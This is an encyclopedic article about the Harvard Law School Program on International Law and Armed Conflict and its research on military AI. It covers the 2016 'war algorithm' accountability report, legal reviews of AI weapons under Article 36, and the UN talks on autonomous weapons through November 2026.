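# Naz Modirzadeh and Harvard PILAC's research on technology and armed conflict

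## The program, its director and its work with governments

The Harvard Law School Program on International Law and Armed Conflict (HLS PILAC, or PILAC) began in 2014 with seed money from the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs. Its researchers study the rules on when a state may go to war and how it must fight, human rights law, international criminal law and state responsibility (the rules on when a state has broken international law and what it must do to repair the breach). Since 2016 they have also published on algorithms and artificial intelligence (AI) in war.

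PILAC publishes papers and brings officials, soldiers, aid workers and scholars together to discuss them. It does no advocacy. According to HLS PILAC's *About PILAC*, contributors may express a range of views on disputed questions, but the program takes no institutional positions. A PILAC paper on AI therefore represents the views of its named authors, not those of Harvard or the whole PILAC staff.

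### The director and her colleagues

Naz K. Modirzadeh, the founding director, is a professor of practice at Harvard Law School, a title American universities give to people with long experience outside academia. She is also the school's interim vice dean for its graduate program and international legal studies. According to Harvard Law School's *Naz K. Modirzadeh*, she spent the first decade of her career doing applied research with parties to conflicts, humanitarian organizations and affected communities, mainly in Afghanistan, the Middle East and North Africa. She worked for Human Rights Watch and directed a graduate program in human rights law at the American University in Cairo before joining the Harvard faculty as a lecturer in 2014. When Harvard Law School announced her professorship, she held a non-resident fellowship at the Stockton Center, the international law institute of the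 US Naval War College.

Her scholarship covers the use of force, counterterrorism and the law of war, and much of it examines how lawyers shape the law as they apply it. In 2010 she won the Lieber Prize of the American Society of International Law for "The Dark Sides of Convergence", which criticized the application of human rights law to armed conflicts abroad, judging it by civilians' interests. "Folk International Law" (2014) argued that American lawyers debating counterterrorism had come to treat a loose mixture of legal terms and government policy as binding law. Her 2025 article on how US military lawyers are preparing for large wars continues this work.

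AI is not Modirzadeh's main subject, and none of the five recent publications on her Harvard page has it in the title. She co-wrote the 2016 report that introduced the term "war algorithm". Since then, her role in the AI work has mostly been directing, convening and teaching.

Dustin A. Lewis, the program's research director, is its principal author on AI. He was a senior researcher there when the 2016 report appeared. Lewis is also an associate senior researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), and in October 2025 he helped present a SIPRI report on bias in military AI to diplomats at the United Nations. Gabriella Blum, a Harvard law professor and PILAC's faculty director, was the third author of the 2016 report. She and Benjamin Wittes had already written *The Future of Violence*, a book on robots, germs, hackers and drones.

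### The rules on attacks

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of war or the law of armed conflict, governs conduct during a war and binds both sides, whoever started it. Its fullest rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts the basic rules below as customary law, with some differences of detail.

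Under the principle of distinction, an attacker must tell fighters and military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and direct attacks only at the former. Civilians lose their protection for as long as they take a direct part in hostilities. A bridge or a house becomes a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

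Proportionality forbids an attack, even on a lawful target, when the expected incidental harm to civilians would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The treaty sets no ratio of civilian lives to military advantage. Lawyers judge the attacker on what a reasonable commander would have expected beforehand, so the death toll alone cannot prove or disprove a breach.

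Precautions are the practical steps that the other two rules depend on. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and tactics that minimize civilian harm, and call the attack off if it becomes clear that the target is civilian or the harm would be excessive. They must also warn civilians when circumstances permit.

If software marks a house as an enemy command post, someone still has to confirm that it is one, estimate who else is inside, weigh their likely deaths against the value of the target, and consider whether a smaller bomb or a later strike would spare them. Much of the legal argument about military AI is about which of these steps a machine may perform, and what the people involved must know and do if it does.

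An autonomous weapon system can select and attack targets without further human intervention. A decision-support system informs or recommends military decisions, for example by proposing targets, but a person formally decides. States have not agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons. Delegates to the main UN forum on the subject, the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), were still negotiating a "working characterization" in October 2025, according to UNODA's *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS* (2025). They largely agreed that international humanitarian law applies to such weapons and that people cannot delegate accountability to machines, but they differed over what to prohibit.

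Lavender, software that the Israeli army developed, is a much-discussed example of decision support. It identified up to 37,000 potential targets in Gaza, according to press reports relayed by Swissinfo (2024). Lavender is not an autonomous weapon under the definitions above, because a person had to approve each strike. But an officer with a long list of proposed targets and little time for each may formally make the decision while contributing little of the judgment behind it. The distinction between decision support and autonomous weapons therefore cannot by itself settle whether an attack was lawful.

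### Research Diplomacy

PILAC calls its dealings with officials "Research Diplomacy". HLS PILAC's *Events and Activities* describes this as carrying out and publishing its own research and discussing it with the many kinds of people who deal with the law of war in practice. Staff brief diplomats, government officials and military legal advisers on finished research, and these discussions are also meant to help staff test and revise it. Some sessions are public lectures, while others are simulations in which participants work through a dilemma drawn from a real situation.

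The program worked with governments before it began its work on AI. In early 2016 it planned four working lunches on IHL and the protection of civilians with the UN missions of Belgium, Norway and Switzerland, and HLS PILAC's *UN International Law Lunches* describes 2019 as the fourth consecutive year of informal briefings at missions in New York. On 1 April 2019, Modirzadeh briefed the Security Council on safeguarding humanitarian action. Some papers are written for officials. Lewis and Wiheba wrote *State Reliance on AI for Humanitarian Activities in Armed Conflict* (2026) to encourage government legal advisers to begin forming views on a question that few of them had taken up.

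The first audiences for the AI work were humanitarian. In November 2016, three months after the war-algorithm report came out, Modirzadeh and Lewis gave an online briefing for members of PHAP, an association of aid professionals on whose board she sat. PHAP's *War algorithms and international law* lists the intended audience as legal experts and practitioners who need advanced legal knowledge. The presenters discussed weapons but also pointed out that autonomous technology might guard and transport detainees, treat the wounded or deliver aid, all of which IHL regulates. Speakers and participants brought up material that seemed new at the time: footage of a robotic sentry gun and an unmanned cargo helicopter, the website of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, and the games in which the program AlphaGo had beaten a champion Go player that spring.

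A year later the research reached arms-control talks in Geneva, where the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons, set up by the CCW's member states, opened its first meeting on 13 November 2017. At lunchtime that day the Geneva Academy, a law institute, and the Swiss foreign ministry held a side event for the delegates. The head of the ministry's humanitarian law section moderated. Lewis spoke alongside Maya Brehm, a researcher at the academy who also advised Article 36, a British disarmament group. According to the Geneva Academy's *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2017), the organizers based the session on two studies, the academy's *Defending the Boundary* and the PILAC report, and wanted to restate the existing legal limits on autonomous weapons before states discussed new ones.

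By the end of that week the expert group had adopted a report with conclusions close to the panel's theme. Digital Watch's *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems concludes first meeting* summarizes the report as saying that IHL applies fully to all weapons systems and that states remain responsible for deploying new ones in armed conflict. The side event should not be credited with these conclusions, because the panel and the delegates were both restating existing law, which was the easiest part of the talks to agree on.

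The workshop of 3–4 December 2018 was instead meant to help lawyers and engineers understand one another. PILAC hosted it at Harvard for invited experts, together with the Stockton Center and the regional delegation of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a Geneva-based organization that states have given a special role in promoting international humanitarian law (IHL). According to the ICRC, the premise was that experts in the two fields needed to interact more. The workshop began with what the U.S. Naval War College's *Legal tech experts look at impact of artificial intelligence on international law* calls "boot camps", a primer on IHL for the technologists and a crash course in AI for the lawyers. Modirzadeh told the college that anticipating legal problems required a deeper grasp of "the complex technical dimensions". The partners planned to publish articles from the discussion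 in the Stockton Center's law journal and on the ICRC's blog.

### The diplomats' workshop of 2025

The largest of these events on AI took place on 28 February 2025, when more than 90 diplomats from dozens of UN member and observer states met at Egypt's UN mission in New York. PILAC and the African Union's Office of the Legal Counsel helped organize it. Those who opened the event included Modirzadeh, Egypt's ambassador, the UN's chief lawyer and the African Union's legal counsel.

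Her remarks are among the few she has made about AI in her own name. "At its core, IHL is about human beings," she said, according to Harvard Law School's published account, and she told the diplomats to keep returning to what people must do to ensure that AI remains a tool for upholding the law. She said PILAC runs such sessions because it assumes that "all states make and interpret international law" and that all of them benefit from reliable information and independent research. Customary international law develops from what states do and what they accept as binding, so even a small state with no military AI has a say in the rules, provided it has lawyers who can form a view.

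The teaching started with the technology. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, explained algorithms by way of cooking recipes and fraud-detection software, and separated systems that follow rules written by people from systems that learn patterns from data. Lewis then went through military and humanitarian uses under development:

- decision-support systems that process battlefield information
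- software that recognizes targets
- defenses against cyber operations
- forecasts that help aid agencies decide where to send resources

Modirzadeh and Lewis together taught the foundations of IHL, the rules on attacks and on detention when AI is involved, and ways to uphold legal responsibility when warring parties rely on AI. Much of this came from Lewis and Sweeney's *Exercising Cognitive Agency* (2025), which PILAC had issued the month before. The paper noted that most armed forces in most wars did not yet rely on AI for their operations, but argued that the legal questions deserved attention because some already did. Lewis gave similar briefings in Geneva, The Hague, Kyiv, Seoul and Stockholm in the same period.

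The published record contains little about the diplomats' own contributions. Harvard Law School describes an open and wide-ranging discussion but doesn't report which points the diplomats pressed or where they disagreed. In the last session, representatives of Egypt, the Netherlands and the UN disarmament office discussed multilateral efforts to write guidelines for military AI, and participants committed to continuing the dialogue and working more closely with PILAC. The attendance is good evidence that governments want this kind of instruction, but the account gives no example of a government changing its position afterwards.

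PILAC has since organized a side event with the Swiss government on how IHL applies to the development and use of AI in armed conflicts. Its events page gives no date, but the order of the entries places the event between May 2025 and April 2026.

### Access and independence

PILAC's research examines the conduct of many of its partners. In March 2023 it held a private workshop with the ICRC and the Lieber Institute, the law-of-war center at the US military academy at West Point, on lawyers' roles in large-scale combat. The three met at Harvard on 1–2 April 2025 to discuss respect for international law in current and future conflicts, particularly those that may involve the United States and its allies (HLS PILAC 2025). The program had earlier held seminars with the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy and with scholars at MGIMO, the Moscow university that trains many Russian diplomats.

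Researchers who depend on invitations from armed forces and foreign ministries might soften a finding or avoid a subject to keep that access, and outsiders cannot check what anyone said in a closed meeting. The concern is greater with Switzerland, which paid to establish the program, has joined it in several events and takes part in the negotiations that the research addresses. But closed meetings can also improve the research. A military lawyer is more likely to describe how targeting advice works in practice if the remarks will not be published, and research on that subject is poor without such descriptions.

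PILAC has answered publicly that talking with a government or any other body "does not imply endorsement" of what that body does or believes, and that the program's engagement rests on scholarly independence. This addresses endorsement, but the harder worry is what the program might leave unsaid. The rule against institutional positions does not help much with that either, because it stops the program from criticizing a partner in its own name as well as from taking a partner's side, so criticism has to come from individual authors.

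Modirzadeh had been a fellow at a US military college and had run a private workshop with West Point's lawyers on large-scale combat. In 2025 she published a long article about how American military lawyers were reshaping the law for that kind of war. The article appeared under her name alone, in a student-edited Harvard journal, so it is better evidence of her own independence than of the program's.

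## The 2016 report on accountability for war algorithms

By 2016, one main camp in the debate over autonomy in war wanted a treaty banning "fully autonomous weapons", and the other wanted to regulate them, mostly through the existing law of war. In *War-Algorithm Accountability*, Lewis, Blum and Modirzadeh (2016) joined neither camp, arguing that the two had not agreed on what they wanted to ban or regulate. They proposed looking instead at the "war algorithm" and set out who might be held accountable for one.

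### Ban or regulate

The ban campaign grew out of a 2012 report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, which is separate from PILAC. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots followed in April 2013. In July 2015, thousands of AI and robotics experts and other scientists endorsed an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control".

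The campaigners object above all to letting a machine decide to kill. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* presents this as both a moral and a legal problem, and also raises concerns about security and accountability. In 2016 campaigners also argued that autonomous weapons could never comply with IHL, which would make them unlawful in themselves, and that removing soldiers from the battlefield would make wars easier to wage.

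Their case has since widened. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), another joint report with the Harvard clinic, expects police as well as armies to use autonomous weapons, so it relies on human rights law, which applies in both peace and war. The accompanying press release, *Urgent Need for Treaty on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), names the rights to life, peaceful assembly, privacy and remedy. The campaign now wants a treaty that would both prohibit and restrict autonomous weapons, so it no longer falls clearly on one side of the old division.

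Those who preferred regulation replied that IHL governs every weapon, including weapons that no treaty mentions. They thought states were unlikely to agree on a ban in advance, and wanted to work on rules and monitoring instead. They also worried that a ban would block useful applications of the same technology.

According to PILAC's executive summary, the term "autonomous weapon systems" could mean anything from an automated part of an existing weapon to a platform that senses, learns and launches its own attacks. About two dozen states had endorsed "meaningful human control" without defining it. Lawyers can usually start assessing a weapon without knowing its engineering, because they identify the relevant rule and apply it to the circumstances. But they have to know what kind of thing they are assessing, and they couldn't tell that from the term "autonomous weapon systems".

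The authors also complained that the term, like the CCW talks, covered only weapons. Both left out other uses of the same technology, such as guarding detainees or moving supplies. This criticism of the campaigners is weaker than the one about definitions, because the campaigners object morally to machines that kill and so had a reason to leave out logistics.

### What counts as a war algorithm

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for getting from an input to a result. A war algorithm is any algorithm expressed in computer code, put into effect through a constructed system, and capable of operating in relation to armed conflict.

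The first condition excludes a targeting checklist on paper, although that is also a procedure. The second requires a machine or computer system that carries out the code. In *War Algorithms Will Save Lives Unless They Kill Us All*, an article about the report in the online magazine Inverse, Lewis described this as a manufactured platform that gathers information and helps make a choice. He told PHAP that the term "constructed systems" also avoided the need to decide what counts as a robot. The third condition depends on what the code can do, whatever its designers intended, so navigation software for a delivery van qualifies if it could also drive a supply truck in a war.

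The code in a ship's missile interceptor clearly fits the definition of a war algorithm. It determines whether an approaching object is a missile and calculates how to hit it, and it operates through the interceptor's sensors and gun. Christopher Ford, a military professor at the US Naval War College who spoke in his own capacity, told Inverse that the US Navy's Phalanx could engage four or five missiles in half a second, without an operator examining each one. Phalanx also meets the usual definition of an autonomous weapon, so the concept of a war algorithm adds nothing in this case.

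A self-driving vehicle that transports detainees meets all three conditions but is not a weapon, so talks confined to weapons would not cover it. The broader concept includes it, which matters because IHL protects people in detention, and someone should have to answer if the vehicle drives them through shelling or leaves them locked inside in the heat.

A logistics planner that decides which units get fuel and ammunition also qualifies, though less clearly. The executive summary lists turrets, missile systems and vehicles as constructed systems, but the authors plainly meant to include logistics. Lewis went further in the PHAP interview and mentioned systems that allocate food, clean water and shelter, so a system used by an aid agency could also be a war algorithm.

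The planner also shows that the definition is broader than the concern behind it. The authors were most concerned about a system's ability to help make a choice and carry it out "without further human intervention", but none of the three conditions mentions this. If an officer has to approve the planner's schedule, the software does not carry out its own choices, but it is still a war algorithm. Inverse's account of the definition includes independence from human intervention in the second condition, which makes the concept much narrower. The report keeps the broad definition and treats autonomy as the reason the concept matters.

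### Three kinds of accountability

The report defined accountability as a duty to answer for the exercise of power over the design, development or use of a war algorithm. States and armed forces hold such power, as do programmers, operators, lawyers, industry bodies and armed groups. The report adapted a three-part scheme that an International Law Association committee had devised for international organizations, and called its parts "axes".

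Suppose that a warship's interceptor mistakes a civilian airliner for a missile and destroys it. The first axis, state responsibility, has five steps:

1. Lawyers identify the rule, such as the duty to take feasible precautions to verify a target.
2. They ask whether anyone breached it, which depends on what the crew did and could have known.
3. They attribute the breach to a state. This is simple for a naval crew and harder for a private contractor who updated the software from shore.
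4. They consider whether the state has an excuse that international law recognizes, such as an irresistible event outside its control.
5. If it has none, they determine the remedy, which might be compensation.

The second axis is individual criminal responsibility. A prosecutor must establish that someone committed an international crime, such as a war crime, over which the court has jurisdiction. The court then considers any justification or excuse and, if it convicts, passes sentence. The airliner case might fail at the first step, because a crew that honestly believed it was shooting at a missile did not mean to attack civilians. The state might still owe compensation if the navy had failed to take proper precautions.

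The authors called the third axis "scrutiny governance". It covers monitoring, review and regulation that do not depend on proving a breach or a crime, so it can begin long before anyone fires the interceptor. Independent monitors could examine how the navy tested it. States could adopt codes of conduct or non-binding resolutions, and technologists could agree on standards for their profession. Engineers could also design the system to support legal control, for example by having it keep records an auditor can follow.

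The authors put much of their hope in these softer methods because states rarely provide remedies and courts rarely convict. But they warned that some initiatives had ideological or commercial motives and could become influential despite their flaws. A voluntary code also binds only those who choose to follow it, and a company or army with something to hide has the least reason to sign up. Scrutiny governance seems most useful where it produces evidence, such as test results and system logs, that a court or foreign government could later use.

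### Why learning systems are harder

An engineer can read the rules that programmers wrote for an older interceptor, but a learning system extracts patterns from data, and its makers may be unable to predict a particular result or explain it afterwards. The authors thought such systems challenged four ideas on which the law depends.

Attribution connects harmful conduct to a person or a state. That becomes difficult when the people who collected the data, the company that trained the model, the contractor who installed it and the unit that retrained it in the field all contributed to the conduct. Control is also harder to establish, because a commander may be able to switch a system on and off but not influence how it distinguishes one vehicle from another.

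Foreseeability matters because lawyers judge an attack by what a reasonable commander would have expected at the time. If the system's behavior changes as it takes in new data, its past performance is a poorer guide to what it will do next. Reconstructability is the ability to work out afterwards what happened. Without it, investigators cannot tell whether a strike went wrong because of a reckless order, bad data or a software fault, each of which suggests a different person is responsible.

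Criminal law has the most trouble with this because it looks for a guilty individual. The report's concluding chapter quotes the Nuremberg tribunal's principle that international crimes "are committed by men, not by abstract entities". It also cites M.C. Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone", in which a human operator may absorb the blame for the failure of a complicated system, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. The report acknowledges that armed forces had long used systems with distributed control, but argues that learning makes an old difficulty worse. It leaves open whether criminal law can cope.

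### What the authors found

The evidence in the report is legal and documentary. *Accountability for Algorithmic Autonomy in War*, a summary by Blum, Lewis and Modirzadeh (2016) for the legal website Lawfare, describes a bibliography of over 400 items, a catalog of dozens of states' positions, and profiles of more than three dozen weapons, weapon systems and platforms that commentators had called autonomous. One of the three writers had taken the early analysis to China for academic discussion and criticism.

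They compared Switzerland, the Netherlands, France, the United Kingdom and the United States more closely, which had considered or adopted some of the most elaborate definitions. They then asked whether states had developed a rule of customary international law specific to autonomous weapons, which requires a general practice that states accept as legally binding. They found none, "at least not yet". This was unsurprising, since governments still disagreed about what an autonomous weapon was. The finding describes only the position in 2016, before the CCW's expert group first met.

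Autonomous weapons were still subject to existing law. The report identified relevant rules on the use of force, the conduct of war, human rights, international crimes, arms transfers and outer space. It concluded that IHL and international criminal law already addressed many of the concerns about autonomous weapons, but perhaps not all.

Enforcement was the larger weakness. In December 2015 the parties to the Geneva Conventions had failed to agree on a new forum for discussing compliance with IHL. "War-Algorithm Accountability" took this as a sign that governments did not much want more scrutiny. Weak enforcement is a problem for those who would rely on existing law, since a rule that nobody enforces gives civilians little protection. It does not prove the case for a ban either, because a new treaty would also need to be enforced.

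### Judgments that an algorithm might not be able to make

The authors named four legal judgments that war algorithms might or might not prove able to make:

- presuming that a person is a civilian in case of doubt
- assessing whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage
- recognizing a betrayal of "confidence", which is what separates perfidy, such as faking a surrender in order to kill, from a lawful trick
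- deciding whether the necessities of war "imperatively" demand the destruction of civilian property

The points about doubt and property came from a paper by Switzerland, PILAC's first funder. The authors said only that it was unclear whether algorithms could make these judgments.

Lewis, Modirzadeh and Blum (2017) returned to the list in *The Pentagon's New Algorithmic-Warfare Team*. They conceded that human analysts also find these judgments hard, but they did not know what "training" or "accountability" would mean for an algorithm, whereas armed forces can train people beforehand and hold them to account afterwards.

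Better software can resolve only part of this doubt. Suppose a program correctly estimates an 80 percent chance that a man on a roof is a fighter. The law requires attackers to treat him as a civilian if there is doubt, but it does not specify whether a 20 percent chance of error counts as doubt. Someone has to set that threshold, probably in advance and for thousands of people at once. That person is making the legal judgment, and so has to be accountable as well as the officer who approves the strike.

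### Is the concept too broad?

Almost any program an army runs could meet the definition, and so could much civilian software. Ford responded that an algorithm "is just a computer program" and that armed forces had used such programs for decades. Ford thought the interesting questions began with machine learning.

Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) make a similar complaint about the term "AI" in *Stop Saying "AI"*. They survey military AI from target recommendation and drone swarms to maintenance and office chatbots, and find that the problems of one kind of system often do not carry over to another. For example, a targeting tool may encourage its user to trust it too much, while a chatbot that drafts paperwork may invent facts or give an enemy a way to tamper with it. They warn that rules for "AI" as a whole could be unworkable. They do not discuss the 2016 report, but their argument applies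 even more strongly to "war algorithm", which also covers ordinary software without AI.

The authors chose a broad scope because the technology is modular. The same software can steer an ambulance or an armed vehicle, and a program that recognizes objects in video can help a rescue team or choose a target. A rule limited to finished weapons might not cover a component until someone had built it into one. Lewis also hoped that studying the technical components would show what governments *can* regulate, which might help them decide what they *should* regulate.

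A good example came in April 2017, when the Pentagon created the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, better known as Project Maven. Its first task was to help analysts with drone video from Iraq and Syria, starting with labeling data. Lewis and colleagues pointed out that a label may bear on whether a person counts as a fighter, a civilian or a medic, and therefore on whether anyone may lawfully attack them. Because the software did not fire weapons, talks about autonomous weapons would not have covered it. Lewis and colleagues called the focus on weapons "too constrictive".

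Modularity is a good reason to look beyond weapons, but it does not justify treating every use of the software as one category. The same navigation code raises questions about medical care when it runs in an ambulance and about distinguishing civilians when it runs in an armed vehicle. The law mostly regulates what people do with a thing, so a lawyer cannot determine which rules apply just from knowing that both vehicles contain a war algorithm. "War-Algorithm Accountability" criticized the term "autonomous weapon systems" for failing to settle what lawyers were supposed to classify. Its own term is clearer about what it includes, but it includes so much that lawyers still have to classify the uses themselves. The term is more useful for finding neglected uses of software than for defining the scope of a treaty. Lewis himself told Inverse that "war algorithm" was neither a legal nor a technical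 term of art.

A category as broad as "war algorithms" might also draw attention away from the most dangerous uses. Rebecca Crootof, then at Yale Law School, told Inverse that the law might need a third category for autonomous weapons, separate from ordinary weapons and soldiers. The law regulates the design of ordinary weapons, and it regulates soldiers through training and punishment. An autonomous weapon can make independent decisions, as a soldier does, but nobody can threaten it with punishment. Software that plans logistics doesn't raise this problem.

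The UN talks face a practical version of the same difficulty. In a SIPRI study, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) considered whether states should discuss the two technologies together. Adding decision support to the weapons talks would let diplomats draw on a decade of expertise, but they would have to cover either only the few tools that most resemble weapons or so many that the discussion became superficial. Separate talks could produce two sets of rules that overlap or contradict each other, because the line between the technologies is blurry.

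A large organization can campaign against autonomous weapons and also address other military software, at least when each subject has its own forum. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN-mandated discussions in Geneva that June, covers military AI generally and warns that armed forces are adopting it faster than they can test it. Working on both subjects may be harder for smaller foreign ministries that have only one lawyer to send to both sets of talks.

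### Reception and later use

In October 2016, Kenneth Anderson, a law professor at American University, called the report "an important, original intervention" in an early review on Lawfare, also headed *War-Algorithm Accountability* (Anderson, 2016). He welcomed its reach beyond weapons and thought its catalog of states' positions was valuable enough to publish separately. The main report took up about 100 of the 244 pages, and most of the rest was that catalog. Anderson broadly agreed with the approach but expected to disagree with how the report used the idea of accountability to bridge the gap between people and machines. He left a detailed critique for later.

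Later legal scholars writing about decision support have cited the report for the range of military tasks that software might assist and for its doubt about whether an algorithm could assess proportionality, which requires judging whether harm would be excessive. They have shifted the focus from the machine to the person using it, and ask whether a commander is still assessing proportionality after software has recommended an answer or selected the intelligence on which the answer depends. One argument is that a recommendation based on statistical patterns cannot replace a judgment about a particular attack, even if an officer formally approves it.

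According to Blanchard and Bruun, users of an autonomous weapon must be able to foresee what it will do, whereas speed and misplaced trust may turn users of decision support into passive approvers. This difference also affects legal review. States party to Additional Protocol I must review new weapons before using them, but it remains unclear how far that duty extends to software that only advises. The ICRC argues that it should extend to tools that influence how forces use their weapons.

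## Dustin Lewis's research on AI and the law of war

In 2018 the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Initiative, a philanthropic fund, awarded Modirzadeh and Lewis $280,000 to continue the work on war algorithms for two years. Hwang wrote in *AI Initiative Supporting Independent Analysis on the Algorithms of War* that public discussion had concentrated on machine learning in robots and other physical systems used for attacks, although the likely applications were much broader. The grant was to compare how countries design and deploy war algorithms, and to explore ways to test such software against international law. Lewis led the research, according to his ICRC contributor page.

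### A checklist for legal reviews

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires parties that study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. In *Legal reviews of weapons, means and methods of warfare involving artificial intelligence* (2019), Lewis considered what officials should look for in such a review when the weapon involves AI. He wrote it for a series on the ICRC's blog that followed the Harvard workshop of December 2018.

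Reviewers first need to know which rules to apply, and states disagree about some of them. All accept that indiscriminate attacks are unlawful, but the United States denies that the protocol's provision on civilians who take a direct part in hostilities fully matches customary law. Some governments, apparently including the United Kingdom, were considering whether reviews must also apply human rights law, which traditionally permits less killing. States also disagreed about whether AI needed its own new rule. Careful reviewers in two countries could therefore reach different conclusions about the same weapon.

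Lewis proposed 16 elements that reviewers could consider despite these disagreements. He put them in no order of importance, but they fall roughly into four groups:

- whether people remain responsible: legal agency, attributability, human intent and knowledge, and leaving value judgments to humans
- whether anyone can work out what the system did: explainability and reconstructability
- what the software takes for granted: proxies, normative inversion, representations, biases and dependencies
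- whether people can keep the system within limits: ongoing monitoring, thresholds for deactivation or further review, critical safety features, improvisation and predictive maintenance

A proxy is something software can measure that stands in for something that matters legally. No sensor can detect direct participation in hostilities, so a program might count phone calls to a known fighter or nights spent near a command post. The fighter's mother, or a baker who delivers bread to the post, could produce the same data. The reviewer has to decide whether the program may use that proxy at all.

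Normative inversion means reversing a legal presumption. The law presumes that people are civilians, whereas a badly designed program might treat everyone as a lawful target until something clears them. A designer could cause this unintentionally by having the program sort people into "fighters" and "confirmed civilians" and put anyone it has little information about in the first group. Tests on people whose status is already known might not reveal the problem, so the reviewer would have to examine the program's default settings.

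Lewis gave a more precise definition of reconstructability, which the 2016 report had already raised. Under his definition, investigators should be able to reconstruct the system's inputs, functions, dependencies and outputs in each relevant use, and establish who adopted them. As a guide, he suggested that a court should be able to scrutinize the use. A system that kept its final recommendation but overwrote the sensor data behind it would probably fail this test.

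The element on critical safety features concerns what happens when one degrades. For example, if jamming cuts the link that lets an operator cancel a strike, the weapon should stop attacking, and a reviewer can check before adoption that it would.

Lewis did not claim that international law already obliges states to consider any of the 16 elements, and he did not set a standard for passing a review. A reader who commented on the post asked how certain a system that recommends targets would have to be, and whether it should match a careful human or do better. Considering all 16 elements would not necessarily give a reviewer the answer.

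### Reviewing weapons that keep changing

Many governments may never use such a list. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries are known to review new weapons, although more than 170 are party to the protocol. The United States and Israel are not parties but also review weapons. The United States does so as a matter of policy and denies that Article 36 reflects customary law. Buchan argues that non-parties still have a narrower duty to review weapons, because the Geneva Conventions require them to "ensure respect" for IHL, and they cannot do that without checking a weapon before they field it.

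Buchan also wants reviews to guide commanders on how they can lawfully use a complex system, as well as to keep unlawful weapons out of service. Reviewers do not have to be engineers, but they must understand how developers trained and tested the system. The law allows a commander to conduct a review in the field with a legal adviser, but Buchan doubts that the two would always have the technical knowledge to review an AI system or be able to reach someone who did.

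That limitation matters most for weapons that soldiers and small companies modify near the front. On 15 April 2026 the ICRC brought legal advisers, military practitioners and technical experts together in Kyiv to discuss weapons that many groups develop, acquire and alter. Article 36 works best when a ministry buys a finished product. But if a small company supplies a drone, and the unit flying it adds target-recognition software that it updates every week, each update might amount to a new weapon, and few ministries could complete a full review that often.

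Lewis's thresholds for additional review suggest a partial solution. A ministry could decide in advance which changes, such as adding a new type of target, require another review, and let minor fixes through. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025) adopts PILAC's term for AI and cyber tools but narrows it to those that armed forces use for military purposes. It also draws on experience with cyber weapons, which change over time too, to suggest when a learning system should be reviewed again.

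In Kyiv, Lewis focused on the people using the weapon. According to HLS PILAC, he emphasized that human decision-makers must still carry out IHL obligations with "sufficient cognitive agency" and that it was important to spell out how they would do so for each obligation. He also presented early work on a structured tool for this purpose. The program's account doesn't report what the participants concluded. Focusing on the user makes sense when the software changes every week, because the user's legal duties stay the same. But a soldier in the field is unlikely to discover a hidden bias that a proper review should have caught.

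### What states can do without a treaty

In 2020, the UN talks were at an impasse over whether existing law was enough. In *Three Pathways to Secure Greater Respect for International Law concerning War Algorithms*, Lewis (2020) proposed that, in the meantime, states form and publish positions on the main legal questions, take measures to govern their own conduct, and take steps to influence the conduct of others. He thought each was arguably necessary but none was enough alone.

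A government buying target-recognition software could follow all three. It could publish its view on whether Article 36 covers software that only recommends targets, review the software and restrict its use, and refuse to share intelligence with an ally that used a similar system without restrictions. Doing only one would achieve less. A government can easily publish a position that it never applies to its own forces, and its restraint does little to develop the law if nobody knows about it.

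The proposal's main attraction is that none of this requires other states' consent. Its weakness is that it relies on governments that already want to act. A state that prefers to keep its options open can stay silent about its legal position.

### The UN talks after November 2026

The dispute over new rules has continued. By March 2026 the CCW expert group had drafted a proposal for "context appropriate human judgment and control" over autonomous weapons, ThePrint reported. The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, expected states to miss the 2026 deadline that UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set for a binding agreement. The ICRC considered the draft a sufficient basis for treaty negotiations and in August urged the group to adopt it. The group adopted a weaker version in September.

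The treaty's review conference followed in Geneva in November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that on 21 November the conference instead agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing states to binding rules. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" but accepted that others might see it less positively. Farge's Reuters report, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), described a pledge to develop new rules within two years and said Russian opposition had weakened it.

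*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the final night. At around 2 a.m. the text still committed states to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by 3:30 they were gone. The remaining wording allows a government to take part for two years without accepting that the result will bind it.

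Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns on international law, and blames both the United States and Russia. The evidence against Russia is stronger. Farge reported Russia's opposition as fact, whereas in the story carried by ABC News, activists accuse both countries of blocking stronger language. The ABC News story's reporter himself adds that both want more freedom to develop such weapons.

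The CCW decides by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block an agreement. Earlier in the week, according to Løvold, a clear majority had backed negotiating a binding protocol. The obstacle now seems to be the consensus rule more than an even split among states. In *On 'Responsible AI' in War*, Lewis (2022) had suggested that there might be enough states to pursue legal reform, perhaps outside the CCW. Unless states pursue such reform, government lawyers will have to rely on existing law until at least 2028.

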